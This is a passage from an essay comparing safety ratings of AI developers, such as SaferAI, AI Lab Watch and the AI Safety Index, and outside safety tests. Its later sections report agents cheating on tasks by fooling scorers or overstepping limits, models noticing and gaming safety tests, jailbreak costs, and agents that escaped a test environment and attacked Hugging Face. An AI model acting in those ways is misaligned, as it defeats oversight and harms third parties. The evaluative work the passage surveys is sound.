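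Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the narrower scope. First, a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did only once. For instance, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended testing for unknown dangers, but a reader cannot tell from that paper whether the company still does it. Second, large companies publish more, which gave them an advantage that had little to do with safety. Third, model cards vary so much, even within one company, that they were difficult to score consistently.

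This change means that SaferAI now ignores much real safety work. A company that runs excellent tests and reports them in its model cards gets no credit unless it has also promised to run them. The change also makes it hard to compare the first ratings with later ones. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. Some of the drop may reflect weaker written commitments, since Google DeepMind had dropped its fixed schedule for evaluations, but some may reflect what SaferAI had stopped counting.

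### What SaferAI's scores leave out

SaferAI acknowledges a large gap in its ratings, which score companies' commitments and not their conduct. A company that ignores a detailed framework will therefore look better than it is. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework in August no longer contained them. SaferAI could mark xAI down for the missing thresholds, but its method has no criterion for releasing a model that exceeded them while they were still in the draft.

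They also check whether a provision is present, not whether it is good. For example, xAI will release a model only if, among other conditions, it is dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. SaferAI praised this measurable threshold for its clarity, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. The scorers did consider quality to some extent, though. They gave xAI only 25% and 10% on the two main criteria for such thresholds, partly because it had not explained why these numbers indicate an acceptable risk.

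Companies also change their frameworks faster than the ratings are updated. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The new version drops the promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards are not ready. SaferAI had given Anthropic 50% for that promise, a criterion worth 3.25% of the total, so a zero there would lower Anthropic's score by about 1.6 points. That is more than its one-point lead over OpenAI, although other parts of the new policy might raise the score. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change publicly and at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do when they weakened their own frameworks.

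### AI Lab Watch

For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take to make an AI catastrophe less likely, then looked for evidence of which companies were taking them. He launched the site without funding. He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Stein-Perlman grouped the actions into categories. He weighted the categories and criteria by how important they currently were for safety and how much they revealed about a company. The table summarises the seven companies' scores in six categories during the site's last months.

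| What companies should do | Highest score | Median of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities, including with uplift trials | 44% (Anthropic) | 6% |
| Prepare for models that scheme | 8% (Google DeepMind) | 2% |
| Do and publish safety research, and help outside researchers | 70% (Anthropic) | 25% |
| Prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse | 14% (Anthropic) | 1% |
| Prepare to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers | 5% (Google DeepMind) | 0% |
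| Plan for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon and are hard to make safe | 26% (Google DeepMind) | 0% |

A model that schemes pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to be able to catch such a model, or at least to use it safely, especially inside the company. On security, he asked whether they were preparing to withstand attacks from the world's best cyber forces by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Most of the scores are close to zero, probably because he set these standards for a future that he thought could come soon.

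The two ratings can disagree because AI Lab Watch scores research and SaferAI does not. Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of safety research, scored 52% in that category, and Meta scored 25%. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%, while their own ratings put Meta slightly ahead. Both results can be right, since Meta wrote the more specific framework and Google DeepMind did more of the work on Stein-Perlman's list.

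Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls" and that he endorsed the words more than the numbers. When he announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he mostly saw it as a collection of information. A reader asked why, then, the site had so many numbers. He answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any substitute that he knew of.

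Another reader of Stein-Perlman's announcement, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's position but thought it silly to give percentages based on guesswork. When others disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. I think he had a point. SaferAI at least defines its seven steps in words, but its averages have the same problem. Even if the judgements are rough, a difference between 44% and 6% for testing is informative, but one between 3% and 5% for security is not.

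Readers of the first version had also complained that it seemed to penalise companies for releasing model weights, when it was not clear that open release was bad. This objection matters most for Meta and DeepSeek.

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site, saying that he might return to it or hand it over. Its scores do not cover anything companies have done since, so they are most useful for checking whether a company that lags now was already behind in 2025.

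### The AI Safety Claims project

Even when a company publishes a detailed framework and a full model card, its test results may not support its conclusions. In a companion project, AI Safety Claims, Stein-Perlman read the evaluation reports that companies publish with their models and compared the results with the claim that the model was not dangerously capable.

He concluded in 2025 that the reports from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly did not support the companies' claims. The usual problem was that a company would report that its model did well on, say, a set of biology questions, and then state that the model was below the danger threshold without explaining why such a strong result was reassuring or what result would have been worrying. He also thought the companies were not getting the best performance out of their models during the tests, so the models could be more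 capable than the reports suggested.

The three companies he criticised also scored highest on testing in his scorecard. Critics can fault a company's reasoning only if it publishes its evaluations, so this kind of check is hardest on the developers that disclose the most. A developer that publishes no results avoids this criticism, and only its low testing score shows that anything is missing.

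## Finding the developers that lag in every rating

Five developers appear in all three ratings, and xAI has the lowest latest score of the five in each. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral also score badly, but fewer raters have covered them. Meta's position varies between ratings.

### The scores side by side

The AI Safety Index scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the other two ratings are percentages, so scores can be compared only within a column. A dash means the rater did not cover the company.

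| Developer | Index, Dec 2024 | Index, July 2025 | Index, Dec 2025 | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | No framework | – |
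| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | No framework | – |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | No framework | 1% |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 | No framework | – |
| G42 | – | – | – | – | 24% | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | 18% | 3% |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | 18% | – |
| NVIDIA | – | – | – | – | 16% | – |
| Magic | – | – | – | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | – | – | – | 10% | – |
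| Cohere | – | – | – | – | 8% | – |

The last column shows AI Lab Watch's scores as of 13 July 2025, two months before Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it. The scores seem to have changed little after that, since the later figures Stelling and colleagues quote differ by at most one point. Of the Index columns, December 2024 is the hardest to compare with the others because the Future of Life Institute revised its indicators before the July 2025 edition.

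"No framework" and a dash mean different things. SaferAI scored only companies that had published a safety framework, so a company that published nothing avoided a low score. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, that promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. If the six companies that broke their promise each got 0%, the median would drop from 18% to about 14%, and xAI, at 16%, would be slightly above it.

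### Three leaders and a gap

Anthropic has the highest score in every column. OpenAI and Google DeepMind take second and third place in AI Lab Watch and in all four editions of the Index, though not always in that order.

The first edition of the Index hardly separated them from the rest, with only 0.21 points between OpenAI in third place and Z.ai in fourth. The gap between third and fourth place grew to 0.53 in July 2025 and 0.91 in December 2025, then fell to 0.69 in July 2026.

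In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave each of the three leaders a higher letter grade than any of the other six companies in all six domains, so changing the domains' weights could not move a company from one group to the other. In July 2025, the leaders were not ahead in every domain. Google DeepMind had a D for governance, below xAI's C- and the D+ that both Chinese companies received.

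In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute thought the lower group might soon close some of the gap, citing Meta's new framework and Z.ai's work on a plan for existential risk. In the next edition Meta did move closer, but the average score of xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell from 1.07 to 0.72, while the leaders' average stayed at about 2.3.

SaferAI's scores divide the companies differently. Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead, seven companies score between 16% and 24%, and three score 11% or less. Google DeepMind and xAI are both in the middle group, and xAI is only two points below the median. SaferAI's ratings alone therefore give little reason to single out xAI.

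### What changed between December 2025 and July 2026

Seven of the eight companies rated in both editions scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025. The table compares the July results with the Future of Life Institute's December grades.

| Developer | Change in score | Domains with a higher letter | Domains with a lower letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.22 | 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic | -0.01 | 4 | 2 |
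| OpenAI | -0.03 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | -0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | -0.11 | 2 | 3 |
| Z.ai | -0.24 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | -0.52 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | -0.55 | 0 | 4 |

Most of these changes are too small to interpret. One harsher reviewer in a panel of five could lower a score by 0.2, so smaller changes are best ignored. The changes for all three leaders and Alibaba Cloud are below 0.2, and those for Meta and Z.ai are borderline.

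The drops in xAI's and DeepSeek's scores are large enough to take seriously. A generally stricter panel doesn't explain them well, because it would presumably have lowered the leaders' scores too. But the panel could have become stricter about missing evidence, which would hurt only companies that publish little. xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all lost marks in the same three domains (risk assessment, governance and information sharing), which would fit that explanation.

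Over the last three editions, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in December and then fell to 0.47, so the December score looks like the outlier. Z.ai's score fell, rose and fell again, and the first two changes were about half a point each. Scores seem to swing a lot for companies that raters have little information about, so a single edition is a poor basis for judging those companies.

xAI's record is different. Its score rose by about half a point after the first edition, held for one more, and has now dropped below where it started. Meta is the only company whose score has risen in every edition, and it has doubled since December 2024. The latest step is small, but together with the earlier ones and the better letters in four domains, it is reasonable evidence that Meta's grades really have improved.

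Changes in rank exaggerate changes in score. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta climbed from sixth to fourth place between December and July, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. But in December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, and Meta was 0.07 points behind xAI. Meta would have come fourth in July even with its December score, because the scores of the companies just above it had fallen.

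### How closely the Index and SaferAI agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Five companies have scores from both the Index and SaferAI:

| Developer | Rank in SaferAI | Rank in Index, Dec 2025 | Squared difference | Rank in Index, July 2026 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
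| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **6** | | **2** |

The usual formula for Spearman's correlation is 1 - 6S/(n(n² - 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of companies. With five companies, n(n² - 1) is 120, so the correlation is 1 - 36/120 = 0.7 for December 2025 and 1 - 12/120 = 0.9 for July 2026.

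Five companies are too few for these high correlations to prove much. They can be ranked in only 120 ways, so a random ranking would have a 12% chance of reaching 0.7 or more and a 4% chance of reaching 0.9 or more. The correlations are also sensitive to small changes in score. If SaferAI had given Google DeepMind 22% instead of 20%, they would be 0.9 and 1.0.

The whole increase from 0.7 to 0.9 comes from Meta and xAI changing places in the Index. SaferAI's ranking is the same in both calculations, so the increase does not mean that the raters are converging.

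The Index borrows its framework indicators from SaferAI, but that does not explain why the two ratings agreed in July. The companies' overall scores are far enough apart that all five would keep their places if the frameworks domain were left out, and the correlation would be 0.9.

AI Lab Watch ranks the five companies in the same order as the July 2026 Index, except that it puts Google DeepMind above OpenAI, so the correlation is again 0.9. It also covers DeepSeek, which ranks below the other five in both ratings. Stein-Perlman's scores are almost a year older than the Index's grades, which weakens the comparison. In July 2025, when both raters published at about the same time, he put Meta slightly above xAI, while the Index's reviewers put xAI slightly above Meta.

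All the raters rank Anthropic first among these five developers and, in their latest scores, xAI last. They disagree mainly about Meta and Google DeepMind.

### Why SaferAI puts Meta above Google DeepMind

Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, but it scored 16 points lower on AI Lab Watch and scores 0.69 points lower in the latest Index.

SaferAI scores Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally. Meta leads by six points on risk analysis, four on governance and one on risk identification, while Google DeepMind leads by seven on risk treatment. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead to firmer commitments to work out how a catastrophe could come about and to monitor models after release. Meta scores 41% on the first of these, the highest of any company.

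The gap is much larger in AI Lab Watch. Multiplying the difference in each category by the category's weight gives the number of points that category adds to Google DeepMind's lead.

| Category in AI Lab Watch | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preparing for models that scheme | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
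| Safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |

Testing and research account for about 70% of the lead. SaferAI scores neither directly, so the two raters disagree mainly about what to measure. Without research, Meta's own 5% would fall to less than 1%.

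The Index's grades for safety frameworks support the same conclusion. Google DeepMind and Meta both received a D+ in July 2025. Google DeepMind pulled ahead in December, with a C+ to Meta's D+, but in the latest grades it has a C and Meta a C-. The two companies are fairly close on written commitments. Google DeepMind's lead is much larger in risk assessment, where it has a C+ and Meta a D+.

Microsoft shows a similar pattern. SaferAI gave it the median score for its framework, but AI Lab Watch gave it only 3%, including 1% for testing. The institute has never graded Microsoft, so there is no third score to help resolve the difference.

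Google DeepMind belongs with the leaders when the aim is to identify lagging developers. Another developer's one-point lead over it in one rating can't outweigh Google DeepMind's large leads in two others, especially when the first rating covers only promises.

### Whether the order depends on existential safety

A sceptic about catastrophic risk would most want to remove the existential safety domain. The reviewers gave all six lower companies an F for it, so the domain might seem unable to affect the order among them.

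An F covers such a wide range of averages that it could hide differences worth up to 0.12 points overall. The gaps between neighbouring companies, from Meta down to Mistral, are 0.44, 0.01, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.14. Only the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is small enough that the domain could have decided which ranked higher, and the order of those two means nothing anyway.

Removing the domain would also leave Meta in the lower group. Google DeepMind would still lead it by 0.57 to 0.77 points on the other five domains, depending on the exact averages behind the letter grades.

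A harsher test uses only risk assessment and current harms, the two domains that depend least on documents and public positions. The leaders stay on top. Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come next, too close together to rank, because Meta has a better grade than the other two for risk assessment but a worse one for current harms. xAI and DeepSeek come below them, with the same two letter grades in opposite domains, and Mistral has an F in both.

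Mistral's rank depends the least on how the domains are weighted. It has the lowest letter grade, or ties for it, in every domain, so no weighting of those grades would put it above another company. These grades come from only one edition, though.

### Which developers count as laggards

xAI is the clearest laggard in the sense defined earlier. It has never scored above 1.23 in the Index, and it had 3% in AI Lab Watch. In SaferAI's first ratings, as Chow reported, xAI scored 0 out of 5, while Anthropic led with 2.2. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that xAI had published almost nothing on risk management, and hoped that this would change within six months.

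xAI has since published a framework, which lifted it to an ordinary overall score of 16%. But its 5% for risk treatment is the lowest of all twelve companies, below even Cohere's 12%. Its low position therefore doesn't rest on the Index alone, although SaferAI's evidence is weaker than the other two raters'.

DeepSeek also lags in every rating. It came last of seven in the July 2025 edition, next to last in both later editions, and last in AI Lab Watch. Two raters working separately reached similar conclusions about it.

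The case against Mistral is newer and rests on a short record of two ratings. It placed last in July 2026, and in 2024 SaferAI judged its risk management "very weak", the same label that Meta received. The two ratings agree, although they were made nearly two years apart and used different methods.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are harder to classify because only the Future of Life Institute's panels have graded them. Z.ai scored well below the leaders in the last three editions of the Index, and Alibaba Cloud did so in both editions that included it. A second rater might treat Chinese companies differently, so it seems fairer to call these two probable laggards.

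Meta only partly fits the pattern. It was last of six in the first Index and is now fourth of nine, and SaferAI ranks it fourth of twelve. It still trails all three leaders in every domain of the Index. A good explanation of why developers lag should account for Meta, which has moved up from the bottom, as well as xAI, which started near the bottom and has gone back down.

Cohere, Naver and Magic have the lowest scores in SaferAI's study, at 8%, 10% and 11%, but they don't meet the definition of a laggard because neither of the other raters covers them. A developer further from the frontier can have a very thin framework without appearing in the Index.

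Their scores are also mixed. Naver got 17% for governance, more than xAI, Meta or Google DeepMind. Cohere is weak nearly everywhere, with 5% for risk analysis and 7% for both risk identification and governance. Weaker models can presumably do less damage, so a poor framework at Cohere may matter less than one at xAI. The Index covers only nine companies, so it can't show whether these three are the worst in the industry.

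## Checking whether a low score means weak practice or weak disclosure

A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing gets about the same grade as one that never tests them. xAI's score nearly halved in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI had returned the survey for the previous edition but not for this one. Reviewers therefore had less information about the company, and its lower score may mean that its safety work got worse or only that it disclosed less.

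Other evidence can help show whether a low score reflects weak practice or weak disclosure. A company that is secretive about everything may be keeping good safety work private too, but one that publishes freely on other subjects has less excuse for silence on safety. Outsiders can also compare a company's promises with what it did, and they can test its models even if it discloses nothing.

### How open the companies are in general

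Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models after release. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the indicators had changed and some companies were new.

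Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best. IBM scored 95, and two smaller firms, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66. Much of this is probably because business customers often want to know what a model was trained on before their lawyers let them use it. The big chatbot makers were mostly in the middle, and xAI tied for last place with Midjourney, which makes an image generator.

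| Developer | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, Dec 2025 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.67 |
| Google | 41 | 2.08 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.31 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1.02 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.10 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.98 |
| Mistral | 18 | – |
| xAI | 14 | 1.17 |

The same three companies lead both columns, and the rank correlation for the seven companies with both scores is 0.71. In this small sample, companies that are more open in general tend to get higher safety grades.

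DeepSeek publishes detailed papers on how it trains its models, and it scored only three points below OpenAI for transparency, but its safety score was less than half of OpenAI's. General secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for DeepSeek's low safety grades, though a much better one for those of xAI and Mistral, which tell the public little about anything.

A developer can release a model's weights without being transparent about the model. DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral all release weights, but all four scored lower than Anthropic, which releases none.

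### What became of the promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the companies kept them, using 30 yes-or-no indicators such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

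The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Cohere, which has the lowest score in SaferAI's study, scored 43%, and Apple came last with 13%. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is one indicator and Google's lead over Meta is three. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not among the sixteen companies scored, so these scores provide no evidence about the clearest laggards.

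It also measures disclosure more than its title suggests, because Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company that kept a promise quietly got a zero. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies got nothing. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. The first figure must be right, because the individual scores it reports add up to at most 8 of the 48 available points.)

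Companies have good reason not to describe their security in full, since the details could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators, so some disclosure is possible. Meta probably scored zero because it had publicly released the weights of its main model and so had much less to protect.

A company can also get credit for more than it does. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In the July 2026 Index, a reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding.

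The Seoul commitments are easier to check because companies promised to publish something. The twelve companies in SaferAI's study had done so, but six of the other eight signatories (01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai) had not. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

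Mistral may have a safety framework that it has given to the EU's AI Office but not published. It signed the EU Code of Practice, whose safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to write a framework and give it to the office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to deal with the risks. An unpublished framework would make Mistral's practice better than its F for safety frameworks suggests, but it would not fulfil the promise made at Seoul to publish one.

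### Two late safety reports

After xAI released Grok 4 without a model card on 9 July 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, the missing model card reflected weak disclosure rather than a lack of testing.

xAI published Grok 4's model card on 20 August, six weeks after releasing the model, and it did not make the company look better. Grok 4 had exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version that month. The draft arguably did not apply to Grok 4, because it covered only future models that xAI had not yet started to develop. Even so, dropping thresholds soon after a model exceeds them gives outsiders little reason to trust the company's next ones.

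Google DeepMind also published its safety results late. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, published a six-page model card on 16 April and gave fuller test results on 28 April. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The fuller results mattered because they showed, after the public had been using the model for a month, that it had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, though Google concluded that it had not reached the threshold itself.

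Google published its first model card only about three weeks faster than xAI did, so the two companies look similar on punctuality. But Google had tested its model against thresholds that it then kept, so its lapse was mainly in disclosure, while xAI's late disclosure revealed a problem with its practice.

### Why Chinese developers may publish less

Unlike xAI and Mistral, Chinese developers have a domestic regulatory reason to publish little about safety. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must generally carry out a security assessment and register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2025 national standard sets out the tests, including one in which a model should refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it must not answer. The results go to the regulator, so a company that has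 met its requirements gains little in China by also publishing a voluntary policy.

These rules do not cover everything the raters look for. The required tests mostly check for forbidden political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. A safety framework from a Chinese standards body discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, but it is guidance, not law. A Chinese developer could probably obey every binding rule without running the dangerous-capability evaluations the raters want.

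In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, citing an unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks such as self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but had not published the results. If this is true, DeepSeek's F for risk assessment partly reflects a failure to publish. One anonymous source is weak evidence, though, and nobody outside the company can tell how good the tests were.

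The Future of Life Institute adjusts for this by including summaries of Chinese regulation in its grading sheets, so readers can't work out how many points the adjustment is worth. It seems to help the Chinese companies. The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the country's regulation rather than leadership by the companies. However, the reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

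The grades suggest that some unfairness remains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment, where reviewers rely heavily on what companies report about their own tests, while Meta got a D+. For current harms, where outsiders' tests of the models count for more, both Chinese companies got a C- and Meta got a D-. We would expect this pattern if the Chinese companies' models behave better than their disclosures suggest. The comparison is imperfect because lawsuits and press investigations in the United States lowered Meta's grade, and Chinese companies may face less of both.

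Chinese law can't explain why DeepSeek scored only about half as much as either Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud in July, since all three work under the same national rules.

### What outsiders find when they test the models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions in July 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI counted a model as broken when a single reusable attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

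| Model | Developer | Estimated cost to break |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Over $14,000 (no successful attack found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Over $14,000 (no successful attack found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The dollar figures are rough. They assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools, and an expert could probably do better. FAR.AI also warns that withstanding the attacks does not certify a model as secure, since the researchers did not try every known attack. But the gap between $58 and $14,000 is far too large for these uncertainties to explain.

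Every weakness that FAR.AI found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. Grok and Gemini are therefore behind their peers here, and the limits of current science don't explain the gap.

xAI's result agrees with its grades, but Google's does not, because the July Index gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. Risk assessment covers whether a company finds out how dangerous its models are, and a company can do that well while doing a poor job of preventing misuse.

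Google's models had also done badly in earlier safety tests. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability tests but trailed other frontier systems in safety.

A newer set of tests covers more models. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, for example by fooling the scoring system or overstepping a limit. It uses 25 scenarios, with several runs of each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, give these results, among others:

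| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

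Models from Z.ai, Moonshot and NVIDIA were among the open-weight ones that did badly, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The margins of error are so wide that the order of neighbouring models means little. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, could be from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Cheating rates also vary a lot within one company. Google's worst model cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than Neon did. A single test result is therefore a weak basis for judging a developer. xAI is an exception because a second group, using a different test on a different Grok model, also found it far behind.

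Google's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse seem to have improved since the summer but not to have caught up. A single attempt to bypass Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google does better on a benchmark that measures whether agents obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on it, while attacks on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94% of the time when attackers had 15 attempts.

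Gray Swan sells private evaluations to the industry it rates, though it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places in the cheating test. FAR.AI had already found OpenAI's safeguards strong, so Gray Swan isn't the only evaluator to report a good result for OpenAI.

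However, a real incident counts against OpenAI. In July 2026, agents it was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later. The newer GPT-6.2 models may well behave better, but a benchmark of 25 scenarios can't rule out another such incident.

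### Tests of open-weight models

Open-weight models are harder to compare fairly with closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched a safety index on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. The index combines five evaluations and covers 56 models, according to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026). It rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, since otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest.

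The firm tests closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without filters, because a determined attacker could do the same. This is realistic, but DeepSeek and Mistral get no credit for filters on their own chatbots. A low score in this index could reflect the decision to release the weights as much as careless training.

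The index is also partly connected to Gray Swan's tracker. Gray Swan supported the list of risks that accompanies the index, and the list's five general risk areas closely match those in the tracker. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which make AI models themselves, helped develop the list.

Open-weight models can still do well on safety tests. Arena, the company behind the leaderboard that the Future of Life Institute uses to pick developers, tested 15 of them on 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*, reports that the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

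Moonshot and MiniMax are both Chinese and both released their weights, so neither Chinese law nor open release explains the difference between them. MiniMax, one of the Seoul signatories missing from SaferAI's study, has both a missing document and a weak model.

Good results may deserve less trust than bad ones, because models can behave better when they notice a test. Vincent Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that passes a test it has recognised might do worse in ordinary use, while one that fails is unlikely to do better.

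### Which grades hold up

FAR.AI tested no model from Meta, Mistral or the three Chinese developers. For these companies, the best evidence independent of their own reports comes mostly from the standard safety tests and documented incidents in the Index's current harms domain.

| Developer | Evidence beyond its own reports | What its overall grade probably reflects |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Weakest safeguards of four models, frequent cheating, reports of mass-produced sexual images of minors | Weak practice |
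| DeepSeek | Poor results on standard safety tests | Weak practice, and some silence |
| Mistral | Poor results on standard safety tests | Weak practice, and some silence |
| Z.ai | Middling grade for current harms, poor result on cheating | Some of both |
| Alibaba Cloud | Better test results than reviewers expected | Weak disclosure to a large extent |
| Meta | Serious child-safety incidents | Weak practice in ordinary product safety |
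| Google DeepMind | Weak safeguards against misuse, good resistance to hidden instructions | Good testing and research, which hide weaker safeguards |

The evidence that a low score reflects weak practice is strongest for xAI. It is one of the most secretive companies, so poor disclosure alone could have explained its score, but two outside groups found its models far behind those of its leading rivals. The reports about Grok and sexual images also concern harm that had already happened, which no safety document could have undone.

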